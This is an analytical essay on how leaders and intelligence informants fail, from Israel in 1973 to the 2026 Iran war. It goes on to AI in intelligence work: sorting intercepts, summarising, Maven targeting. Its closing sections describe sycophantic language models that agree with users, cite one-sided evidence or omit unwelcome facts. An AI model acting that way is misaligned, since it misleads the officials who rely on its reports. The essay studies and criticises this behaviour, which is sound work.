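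### Publishing the raw reports

A leader who can't get a useful endorsement, or no longer values one, can publish raw reporting himself. The White House did this in July 2026, when it released a collection of reports on the 2020 election, including the undated CIA note about China. A task force it had set up to search the classified archives assembled the collection. The agencies' finished assessment had concluded that China did not intend to try to affect the election.

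The White House chose the reports to support a claim the president had already made. Like the leader who sees four reports out of twelve, readers could not tell what the task force had left in the archive. A finished assessment can still be wrong, and the public may benefit from seeing the evidence behind it.

Rovner usually classes cherry-picking as neglect, but he counts it as politicization when leaders select reports to show analysts what is acceptable. Curlee fears that the release will have this effect on analysts. She expects case officers to learn which reports may be used for political purposes years later, and foreign services to share less. These are predictions, made eleven days after the president's speech.

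### The administration's case

The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. Gabbard called the leak of the Venezuela assessment a "politicization of intelligence", and her deputy chief of staff described the two dismissed officials as "Biden holdovers" who had politicized their work. The general suspicion has some basis, since analysts' own preferences do sometimes influence their work, and Bollfrass adds that officers who fail to change a policy from inside may leak to the press. But a leak doesn't prove that the analysts were wrong, and it may not have come from them. Betts thinks most leaks probably come from other departments that receive the reports.

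The administration has better evidence about an assessment from the last weeks of the Obama presidency, in which the agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Ratcliffe's CIA reviewed it in 2025. The reviewers found that the assessment was written on a compressed timetable and that secrecy rules had kept too many people from seeing the material. It also included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior analysts. Curlee accepts that these were real problems.

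Rovner's method for judging such accusations gives this complaint some support. He looks first for documents showing that policymakers pressed for a particular finding. If there are none, he calls a case politicization only if he finds complaints from several sources, a sudden departure from normal procedure, and an assessment that conceals doubts or disagreements. The 2016 assessment clearly departed from normal procedure, and analysts objected at the time. But its authors had an innocent reason to hurry, since the administration they served was about to leave office.

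A bad procedure can still produce a correct conclusion. The Senate intelligence committee examined the assessment and endorsed it with support from both parties, including Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state. Republicans on the House intelligence committee criticised it at length in a September 2020 report that Gabbard released in 2025. Betts adds that the agencies never claimed that Trump's campaign had colluded with Moscow, although Trump treats that accusation and the one they did make as the same.

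Betts considers the administration's abuses far worse than any lapses by intelligence officers. But he thinks both parties now use the charge of politicization as a weapon, and that neither will accept evidence from the other. He expects whichever party is out of power to assume that the agencies are not objective. Accurate assessments would then do less good, because half the country's politicians would have a ready excuse to dismiss them.

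### The complaint about Central Command

In August 2015 the New York Times reported that civilian analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency had accused officials at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, of "improperly reworking" their conclusions about the war against Islamic State. The analysts said the changes made the campaign look more successful than it was. Critics of President Obama soon called the changes politicization on behalf of the White House.

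Rovner's theory gave him reasons to doubt this. He wrote that month in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that Obama's commitment was vague, since Obama said he wanted to destroy Islamic State but was reluctant to send ground troops. Opposition at home was also weak, because enemy fire had killed no Americans since the air campaign began a year earlier. A president in that position had little need for an endorsement from intelligence agencies, and nobody had produced evidence that the White House was involved.

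Someone at Central Command could still have slanted the reports. Rovner thought officers there might have let their hopes for the campaign colour their conclusions, or that the DIA's analysts might have exaggerated their pessimism because they wanted the United States to do more. The two groups may also have measured success differently. The campaign was going well if success meant killing many fighters without losing American troops, but not if it meant recapturing territory and seeing political progress in Iraq and Syria.

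The Pentagon's inspector general reported in early 2017 that investigators had not substantiated the most serious charge, that officers had falsified intelligence, and had found no systematic effort to distort it. The investigators did find that many analysts believed their leaders were distorting intelligence, and they criticised how those leaders had managed and communicated with their staff.

This clears the command of the worst accusation, but subtler slanting would have been very hard to detect. A senior officer who edits a gloomy draft may be correcting an analyst's oversight or protecting the commander's reputation, and the edited text can look the same either way. The analysts' shared belief is evidence that something was wrong, though people who work together and resent the same editor may not have reached it independently. If analysts had softened their drafts because they knew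 their superiors were optimistic, as Prendergast's model predicts, investigators would have found no order to do so.

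## Is it more often the leader or the informant who fails?

Betts gave the best-known answer in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which argues that the leader is usually the one who fails. In a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that the people who collect raw reports seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally make them, and the leaders who read the analysts' work make most of them. The assumptions behind a leader's policy narrow what he notices, and his workload leaves him little time to reflect. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so Betts did not expect reorganising the agencies to prevent many failures.

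A leader who dismisses warnings will usually look sensible. Betts recounts a story in a footnote about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, and he always told them they were wrong. He was right about 96% of the time, but he was wrong about both world wars.

Jervis, who thought politicization was not the main cause of the Iraq failure, explained why even an honest agency will clash with a president. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his argument. Presidents want the agencies' backing to sell a policy, as Rovner also says, but they also need to feel at ease with it. They therefore persuade themselves that their policy is better than the alternatives in every respect, which is rarely true. An analyst's doubts make that belief harder to hold. Jervis added that a leader's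 confidence can be useful, because a president who visibly doubts his own policy may discourage the people carrying it out.

Some failures are nobody's fault. When members of Congress complained that U.S. intelligence agencies had missed the 1974 coup in Portugal, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked why Washington should have known more than the government that fell.

In other cases the leader and the informant fail together. Before the Iranian revolution of 1979, according to Kitchens, American policy was based on the assumption that the Shah would stay in power. Officials did not ask whether he would, so analysts had little reason to examine the question. The embassy had no direct contact with religious leaders until March 1978, and the agencies argued over a national estimate that they never finished.

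### Israel in October 1973

Israel failed to anticipate the attack by Egypt and Syria on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Betts noted that this failure was unusual. Leaders usually chase the latest raw report and neglect the analysts' considered judgment, but the Israelis trusted that judgment and disregarded the raw reports.

Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission (1974), put most of the blame on military intelligence, the only body in the country that assessed intelligence for its leaders. Its analysts held to the belief, later known in Israel as "the conception", that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. When both armies massed at the front in unprecedented strength, the analysts concluded that the Egyptians were holding an exercise and the Syrians were preparing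 to defend themselves. On 5 October they still rated the chance of war as "low". At about 4:30 the next morning their director, Eli Zeira, told the army that war would begin at 18:00 that day, but it began at about 14:00.

Israel's leaders did not get this assumption only from Zeira. Shalom (2024) describes a government meeting on 24 April 1973 at which Zeira told ministers that Egypt was very unlikely to attack in May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, then set out the broader strategic thinking himself. Rovner would call this agreement between leaders and intelligence "excessive harmony".

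A false alarm that spring made the assumption harder to challenge. In May, the Israeli command took the danger of war more seriously than it would in October, but no attack came. Betts writes that David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, complained that after this mistake he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

Leaders also believed they would get plenty of warning. Israel had planted listening devices on telephone and cable lines in Egypt, and the few officials who knew about them called them an "insurance policy". Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* recounts that the devices had shown in May that the Egyptians were only holding exercises, which convinced senior officials that they could count on at least 48 hours' notice. After the Egyptians found some other Israeli equipment that summer, the army used the devices only intermittently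 to protect them, and gave only Zeira the authority to switch them on.

Former officers say that in the week before the war, Zeira's subordinates asked him several times to activate the devices, and he refused. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked him whether anything was unusual on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Elazar later said that he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes.

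Silence from a listening device is evidence only if the device is on. Suppose Dayan put the chance of war at 50%, and suppose working devices had an 80% chance of picking up signs of a real attack and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Silence from working devices would then lower the chance of war to about 17%. If the devices were off, their silence should have left it at 50%. Zeira could therefore mislead Dayan without telling him anything false about Egypt, as long as Dayan wrongly believed the devices were on.

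Researchers still disagree about whether Zeira did this on purpose. Uri Bar-Joseph of Haifa University, whose research The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* summarises, thinks Zeira knew what his superiors believed and chose not to correct them. Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator proving that the devices ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night to Friday morning, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis accepts that the devices were on, but puts more of the blame on Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, who thought Egypt would not attack while secret diplomacy was under way.

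Zeira's document does not answer the main charge, because his superiors thought the devices had been on all week. But Kipnis makes a good point that the devices might have missed the order to switch from exercise to attack anyway. He says the Egyptians delivered it by hand, in envelopes.

Raz argues in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* that Zeira did mislead Elazar but was serving Dayan, who knew the devices were off and wanted the Arab armies to strike first. If so, Dayan was pretending when he asked about the Egyptian lines. Bar-Joseph's simpler account explains the exchange without assuming this.

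The commission recommended that Zeira and Elazar lose their posts. It cleared Dayan because a reasonable minister could have relied on what his generals told him, though it judged only his direct responsibility, not his responsibility to parliament. It was stricter with Elazar, who it thought should have recommended calling up some of the reserves at the start of that week because of the size of the forces facing Israel, even if he didn't believe war was coming.

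### The decision for war with Iran

In early February 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went to Washington to argue for an attack on Iran. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, he told President Trump that a quick campaign could shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. According to press accounts, Trump's senior advisers scorned the idea that force could change the regime. Ratcliffe reportedly called it "farcical" and Rubio used a coarser word. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set out the military risks without recommending for or against the operation.

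The National Intelligence Council completed a classified assessment about a week before the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026). The council expected that after either a narrow attack on Iran's leaders or a broader one on its government institutions, the clerics and the military would follow their procedures for replacing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, if he died. It thought the opposition was unlikely to take power. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. On 8 March Iran's senior clerics chose his son to succeed him, who reportedly holds even more hardline views.

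In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Gabbard had briefed Trump herself days before he decided. According to NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It*, she told him that killing Khamenei would probably bring in a more hard-line government open to acquiring nuclear weapons. She also warned that Iran would rush to close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces and their partners in the region.

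A Just Security contributor calls what happened "permission capture". The intelligence may be sound and the president may have heard it, but he gives more weight to people who give him permission to act than to those who complicate the decision. He does not need to distort his own agencies' assessments if a foreign leader or a loyal aide will give him the endorsement the agencies withhold.

A president who weighed the advice and honestly disagreed with it would look much the same from outside. The contributor replies that Trump was not choosing between two camps of experts, because most of his senior security officials rejected the regime-change plan outright. That is a good reply on regime change, but the White House said its aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop it arming its allies and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. If Trump mainly wanted those things, an assessment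 that the regime would survive was only a partial argument against the war. The reported warning about the Strait of Hormuz counts more against him, because closing the strait would increase the harm done by the war whatever its aim.

Trump also had some reason to distrust the agencies' forecasts. In WTOP News' *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn’t likely to change* (2026), an Associated Press story, a former Trump official points to the agencies' recent mistakes. The agencies had expected the Afghan government to last much longer than it did in 2021, and Kyiv to fall quickly in 2022. Both mistakes were about how long a government would survive an attack, which was also the question in Iran. Because the agencies overestimated one government and underestimated the other, their record was a reason to be less certain about Iran, but it didn't suggest that a collapse was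 likely.

RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* uses military deployments to show that the administration did not take the warnings seriously. If the administration had expected Iran to hit back across the region, the paper argues, it would have moved a wider range of air defences to the Gulf states beforehand. If it had expected trouble in the strait, it might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before the regular navy's larger ships. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a meeting, although a shortage of interceptors could explain part of it.

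Other writers emphasize the damage to the intelligence service. Months before the war, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* (2025) pointed to the prescreening of sensitive assessments and a buyout offered across the CIA. Curlee, in Lawfare, describes the removal of the council's acting chair as part of a deliberate plan. A former chair of the council, writing for USC Dornsife, concluded from Gabbard's congressional testimony that she and other intelligence officials had no part in the decision. The August report makes that conclusion less likely, though a president can hear a briefing from someone he has already excluded from the decision.

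Nine months after Gabbard dismissed its leaders, the council still wrote an assessment that contradicted the president's hopes, so the simplest version of the weakened-service theory does not fit what we know. The dismissals could have done less visible harm by leading Trump's circle to treat such assessments as disloyal. They may also have discouraged analysts from writing others, but we can't tell from press reports how many went unwritten.

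The public record of the decision is incomplete and comes mostly from anonymous officials, who have an interest in showing that they warned against a war that went badly. The council's assessment is the most reliable part of that record because the press had its main findings by 7 March, before anyone knew how the war would turn out. The account of Gabbard's briefing appeared after six months of fighting. The White House did not say whether Trump had been briefed on the council's assessment.

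The clearest exaggeration was Trump's public claim that Iran could rapidly develop a missile able to reach the United States. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which appears in the Hindustan Times as *Trump's Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny*, cites American officials and lawmakers who saw no evidence for it.

### Sorting the cases

For each case, the table shows whether the reporting was slanted and whether the leader accepted it. As a test of how much power the informant had, the last column shows whether honest reporting would probably have changed the decision. "Honest reporting" here means what a competent person could have written from the evidence available at the time, so it may still have been wrong.

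| Case | Was the reporting slanted? | Did the leader accept it? | Would honest reporting have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Partly, but plain warnings also arrived | He believed the reassurance and rejected the warnings | Probably not |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Mistaken at first, then slanted | Yes | The air raid, quite possibly; the wider war, probably not |
| Enemy count in Vietnam, 1967 | Yes | In public, though he knew of the dispute | Probably not |
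| Israel, 1973 | Yes, by a fixed assumption | Yes | Probably |
| Soviet war scare, 1983 | Yes, by officers who doubted the threat | Unclear | Probably not |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Mostly wrong, and too certain | Yes, and officials exaggerated parts of it | Probably not in Washington |
| Iran, 2026 | Not on the known record | No | No, if the press accounts are right |

The answers in the last column are guesses about events that never happened. The best evidence for them is what the same leader did with different information. Stalin read Fitin's plain warning and rejected it. Six weeks after the Tonkin raid, Johnson decided against another raid when a search found no sign of an attack. Meir ordered full mobilisation within hours of hearing on 6 October that war was certain. Israel had also prepared for war in May, when its commanders took the danger more seriously. Meir would probably have called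 up at least some reserves earlier if Zeira had told her that the evidence was alarming and his best source was switched off.

The definition of honest reporting matters most for Iraq. If Bush had known for certain that Saddam had no weapons, he would have found it much harder to go to war. But, as Jervis argued, better analysis in 2002 would only have made the agencies less certain that he had them. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that neither Bush nor Rice read the whole national estimate, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. More careful wording would therefore probably not have stopped Bush, though he might have lost votes in Congress or support in Britain.

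The informants seem to have had the most power in 1964 and 1973. In both cases the leaders had largely decided what they would do if a certain fact was true, and they depended on someone else to tell them whether it was. Johnson had announced that the navy would destroy any force that attacked again, and Israel's defence plans assumed that the army would call up its reserves when military intelligence gave the warning. The leaders also had little time to check. On the afternoon of 4 August the NSA had the only evidence that seemed conclusive, and Zeira's branch was the only one that assessed intelligence for the Israeli cabinet.

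Informants had less influence over policies that leaders had spent months forming. Stalin in 1941, Bush in 2002 and Trump in 2026 had their own opinions and more than one source of advice, so they could turn to another source if a report displeased them. An informant could still influence other people, such as the Soviet generals in 1941 or Congress and the American public in 1967.

By this count, Betts is right more often than wrong. But two of the seven cases are clear exceptions, which is not a small share, and the cases are a poor sample.

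### Why famous disasters mislead

People study these cases because something went badly wrong, or nearly did, which makes leaders look more stubborn than they are. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a leader receives 100 warnings of an attack over the years, and 10 are correct. He can't tell which, and he acts on 80% of both the correct and the false ones. He therefore ignores two real warnings and suffers two surprise attacks. Historians write books about both attacks, but not about the 18 false warnings he was right to ignore. They find an accurate warning in the files for each attack and conclude that the leader did not listen, when in fact he acted on four out of five warnings.

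A leader's successes may go unrecognized. If he acts on a correct warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning seems to have been false. Betts, citing the historian Avi Shlaim, pointed out that this could discredit the analysts who got it right.

In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws on Betts's work for a related proposition that accurate signals are always in the system before a major failure. If so, finding such a signal afterwards does little to show who was to blame. We would also need to know how many false signals arrived with it and whether anyone could have told them apart.

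The same bias can protect informants. If an aide flatters a leader and the policy happens to work, no one holds an inquiry and the flattery stays in the files. To find out how often leaders or informants fail, researchers also have to look at ordinary advice.

### What happens when nothing goes famously wrong

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how leaders and their intelligence services judged an opponent's intentions over several years. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and during Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

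She found that the two groups relied on different evidence. Intelligence services concentrated on the opponent's military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Leaders gave more weight to their own impressions, especially those formed in meetings with the other side, and interpreted its behaviour through what they already believed. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, while American analysts kept judging Moscow largely by its weapons. Neville Chamberlain also trusted his own impression when he met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on Hitler's word.

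Trusting his own judgment served Reagan fairly well and Chamberlain very badly, so a leader who overrules his analysts has not necessarily failed. Yarhi-Milo's work also suggests that many disagreements between leaders and analysts can be explained without flattery or bad faith. She chose three important rivalries between great powers, but she followed each for years, which reduces the problem of looking only at the eve of a disaster.

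For *Informing the Leader* (2022), Robert Schub assembled more than 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War and analysed them with software and by close reading. Advisers tended to report on what their departments specialised in. Diplomats said more about an opponent's political attributes, such as its resolve, while military advisers said more about its forces. Political attributes are harder to assess, so diplomats also expressed more uncertainty.

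A president who listens mostly to his generals may get a more confident picture than one who listens mostly to his diplomats, even if all the advisers are honest. Schub's method can measure how uncertain an adviser sounded, but it can't easily measure how uncertain he should have been.

Schub also worked with Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer and Eric Min on *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), which examines whether advisers affect what presidents do. They collected 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 officials were. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers allowed for his own disposition.

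This is better evidence of advisers' influence than any single case, because it includes meetings that nobody remembers. It doesn't completely separate the advisers' influence from the president's, because he appoints them and often decides who attends. A president already leaning towards force on an issue may invite more hawks, and adjusting for how hawkish he is in general would not fully remove that effect.

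*Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost's book on why leaders start conflicts that go badly for them, finds that leaders with "integrated" national security institutions miscalculated less often. In these institutions, agencies can reach the leader and also see and challenge each other's information. In "siloed" institutions they reach the leader separately, and in "fragmented" ones the leader largely shuts them out. Jost combined data on institutions in many countries with detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States.

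Jost thinks competition explains much of this, because an official is less likely to mislead the leader if a rival can expose him. Israel lacked that competition in 1973, when no other agency was in a position to challenge Zeira's assessment. But institutions that bring officials together and inform them well also make it easier for them to act against the leader, so a leader who fears his officials may prefer to keep them apart and accept worse advice. Such a leader is partly responsible for what his informants get wrong. The comparison can't prove that the institutions themselves prevent mistakes, because leaders who feel secure enough to build them may also be more cautious about starting a war.

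## Where do AI systems already stand between raw reports and leaders?

American intelligence agencies already use AI to translate, sort and summarise raw reporting, and the CIA has announced that AI generated one of its intelligence reports. The agencies have published little about how these systems work or who reads the results. Much of what we know comes from speeches, in which officials tend to mix what AI does now with what they hope it will do.

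### What the CIA has announced

The agencies were wary of AI until recently. In May 2024 the CIA's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that a system that makes things up can behave like "your drunk friend at a bar". He thought this could prompt unusual ideas but was no use for work that has to be exact. That September, SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reported that managers had banned text-generating AI or severely limited its use by analysts. (SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a Washington non-profit that wants the agencies to adopt AI faster.)

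On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an SCSP event that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. A Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel (2026) calls the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) claims that no human was involved. But SCSP, which hosted the event, calls it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

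None of these accounts quotes Ellis's exact words about the report or identifies its subject or readers. A person may have set the question, chosen the sources or checked the text. The announcement shows that AI wrote much or all of one report, but not that an unchecked AI judgment reached a leader.

Ellis also mentioned about 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico reported that the agency had tested these projects, which included processing large datasets and translation. We can't tell from that figure how many of the projects officers now use in their daily work.

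He expects the CIA to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms "within the next couple of years". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this AI will help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards, but "won't do the thinking" for them. Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

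Ellis called the co-workers' jobs "basic tasks". That may be true of editing, but drafting key judgments matters more, because busy leaders are most likely to read that part of an assessment. An analyst who starts from an AI draft also starts from the draft's main point, and may never think of a better one.

In the prepared text of his 30 June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that no approach is free of risk and so promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He wants the CIA to complete most technology purchases within six months, down from as long as two years.

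Correcting course works when mistakes are easy to see. Officers will notice if a translation tool stops working, but if a summary leaves out a crucial report, they may find out only after a surprise attack, or never. Ratcliffe added that "only people can decide which path to follow", but when an AI system selects the reports those people read, their decisions depend on what it kept. Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, noted that guidelines for using AI tools did not directly specify how much human involvement they required.

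By 8 September, according to MeriTalk, Ellis was telling a conference that the CIA was already putting advanced AI models into officers' hands.

### Which jobs the systems do

Agencies use AI most where there is too much material for people to read. Ewbank (2024), a former senior CIA official, writes that the agency uses it to translate and transcribe material and to decide what deserves attention first. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes NSA software that translates more than 90 languages and identifies speakers, so that analysts can concentrate on "the relevant fraction" of millions of intercepts. It also describes Osiris, a CIA system that summarises publicly available material and answers analysts' questions about it. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was also using AI by 2024, but does not say what for.

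Some systems serve military commanders directly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It merges radar signals, satellite images, intercepts and other data into one picture of the battlefield, ranks possible targets and suggests how to attack them. A Pentagon official said it replaced eight or nine separate systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise". Most commanders would welcome that, but they then depend on how the software separates useful information from noise.

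The Pentagon also plans to run models from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and other companies on its classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that quotes the plan.

There is less evidence about the last step, the briefing. The Cipher Brief's article claims that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement", but names none. It also describes a hypothetical ambassador questioning an AI system in the half-hour before a meeting with a foreign counterpart, and says that elements of this already exist. The system would then be the briefer, and no analyst would need to know what it had told the ambassador.

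The table shows where each use falls between collection and briefing. The last column is inferred from what each job involves, because the agencies have not published error rates.

| Stage | What AI does | Status | Can it hide something from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translates and transcribes speech and text | In use | Yes, if nobody checks the original |
| Sorting | Picks out intercepts and documents for analysts | In use | Yes, everything it rejects |
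| Summarising | Condenses public sources (Osiris) | In use | Yes, unless the reader opens the sources |
| Combining data for commanders | Merges reports and ranks targets (Maven) | In use | Yes, whatever it drops or ranks low |
| Analysis | Drafts key judgments, tests conclusions | Planned for all CIA platforms | Less easily, if analysts read the sources themselves |
| Finished report | Wrote much or all of one CIA report | Announced, human role unclear | Unknown |
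| Briefing | Answers a leader's questions directly | Claimed, with little evidence | Yes |

### Messages that nobody reads

Sorting gives a system the most power over what people never see. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages, of which 200 matter, and a system passes 10,000 messages to analysts, including 190 of the 200. That may well be better than any human staff could manage, because without the system most of the million would go unread.

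But the analysts can't tell from the 10,000 messages that ten important ones are missing. If a supervisor had someone read 1,000 randomly chosen rejected messages, the chance of finding even one of the ten would be about 1%.

The missing ten may also be alike. If the system handles one dialect badly, or its developers trained it on an outdated idea of what matters, it will reject the same kind of message every time and for every analyst. Human sorters have blind spots too, but a large staff is less likely to share all of them. When the system rejects messages from a region, the resulting silence may falsely reassure analysts, as silence on the Egyptian lines did in Israel in 1973.

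### Delegating judgment

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, took up these problems in 2026. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name, describes policymakers as delegating to an intelligence service the work of observing the world and making sense of it. If the service hands part of that work to an AI system, it is delegating a second time, and a policymaker who agreed to trust the service may not know this.

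In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easily readable results gradually make it harder to sustain deep understanding and restraint. He calls these pressures "structural rather than intentional" and says they rarely show up as immediate error. If quick, clear reports get more readers than slow ones full of qualifications, analysts will learn to write the quick kind, even if every manager sincerely asks for caution. These analysts are much like Prendergast's yes-men, except that they are adapting to a platform instead of a boss.

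The fluency of AI-written text adds to the danger. A reader can often tell from gaps and awkward phrases in a colleague's draft that he doesn't fully understand the subject. A language model can write as smoothly about a claim the evidence barely supports as about a well-supported one, so an analyst short of time may give the text more weight than it deserves. Junior analysts may also find poorly supported claims harder to spot if they spend less time arguing over drafts with older colleagues.

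Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, said at the SCSP event that analysts should experiment broadly with AI but keep unrefined results from policymakers. This is sensible, but it protects leaders only if the analysts catch the errors first. Other speakers at the event worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust confident-sounding answers from a machine.

AI might also help more of the analyst's doubts reach the leader. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases he saw in his sources usually don't accompany the finished document. It argues that AI tools could record them in a searchable log. That would help keep caveats and dissents from being lost, which is an old problem, but someone would still have to look for them. The 2002 estimate included the State Department's doubts about African uranium in an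 annex, where they did little good.

In *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), some CIA strategists propose that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time, in a continuous exchange, rather than in sequence. Leaders would get warnings sooner, but they would also see more reports before anyone had compared them with other evidence. Kent made the same complaint about collectors who passed their "nuggets" around.

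### Did flattering AI help start the war with Iran?

The claim seems to have started with an article on the website House of Saud, about three weeks after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026. *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* asserts that AI simulations had "projected rapid regime collapse" and that AI logistics models had forecast that securing the Strait of Hormuz would take 12 hours. An automated news site's summary, *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, credits the article to Mohammed Omar and repeats its explanation that the models erred because training on people's ratings had made them flatter their users.

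The idea spread without new evidence. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* relays an argument that flattery by language models "played a central role" in drawing the United States deeper into the confrontation. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, was more careful. He called his piece, *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a "hot take" and wrote only that it was not difficult to imagine some of the Pentagon's leaders succumbing to flattery.

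US Central Command and other headquarters used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles during the Iran war, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026). The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the command declined to discuss particular systems. Klare writes that Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that Claude helped produce about 1,000 ranked targets on the first day.

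Most of this concerns how to fight the war rather than whether to start it. The simulations and assessments are most likely to have influenced the decision to start it, but the reports do not show what the simulations predicted, whether the command ran them before Trump decided, or whether he saw the results. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted on 5 March that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude. None of these accounts links a model's output to the decision. According to Good Morning America, Trump told Time magazine in April that he "wouldn't allow AI" to make lethal decisions, but that does not show what his advisers had read.

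The hopeful prediction also had a known human source, since Netanyahu had made much the same case to Trump in February. Just Security attributes the failure to the president's decision-making, not the analysis. A flattering model could have strengthened Trump's existing hope, but it isn't needed to explain why he had it. Not every model would have encouraged him, either. A reader commented under Marcus's article that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had put the odds of installing an acceptable government at "basically zero" just before the war. That is only an anecdote, and the answer may have depended on how the reader phrased the question.

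In a documented error in the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary Central Command finding, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Both accounts can be true, because software that combines old and new information can make an outdated map look current, and a hurried reviewer may not check its age.

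AI may also have influenced the decision by giving Trump the option of a much faster and larger attack. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that without AI the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way". A president who has such an option may be readier to go to war. An accurate account of what his forces could do would have been enough to have this effect, without any flattery.

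## Do AI systems tell their users what they want to hear?

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models agree with people who are wrong. They call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for intelligence work because analysts and officials usually have an opinion before they ask for a draft or a summary. If the model leans towards that opinion, they may mistake their own view for independent support.

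### Open and hidden agreement

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers used "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. Ye and colleagues sorted these by whether the model favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table applies their scheme to a briefing, using invented examples. The numbers show how many of the 70 papers covered each behaviour (some covered several).

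| What the model favours | Openly | By selection, wording or tone |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | Drops a correct troop count when an official disputes it (44) | Carries on without correcting his wrong figure (11) |
| An opinion | Endorses his view that sanctions will work (30) | Cites mainly the evidence for that view (16) |
| His abilities | Praises his poor memo (12) | Holds the memo to a lower standard without praising it (1) |
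| His feelings | Assures him that his anger is justified (11) | Leaves out criticism that might upset him (5) |

The behaviours in the right-hand column are harder to notice, and researchers have studied them less. They are probably also more dangerous in a briefing. A model that mainly cites evidence supporting an official's view is cherry-picking, even if every sentence it writes is true.

Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's validating language and its one-sided facts separately. The validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Developers could therefore remove the compliments, which users notice, and leave the one-sided facts that shift users' attitudes.

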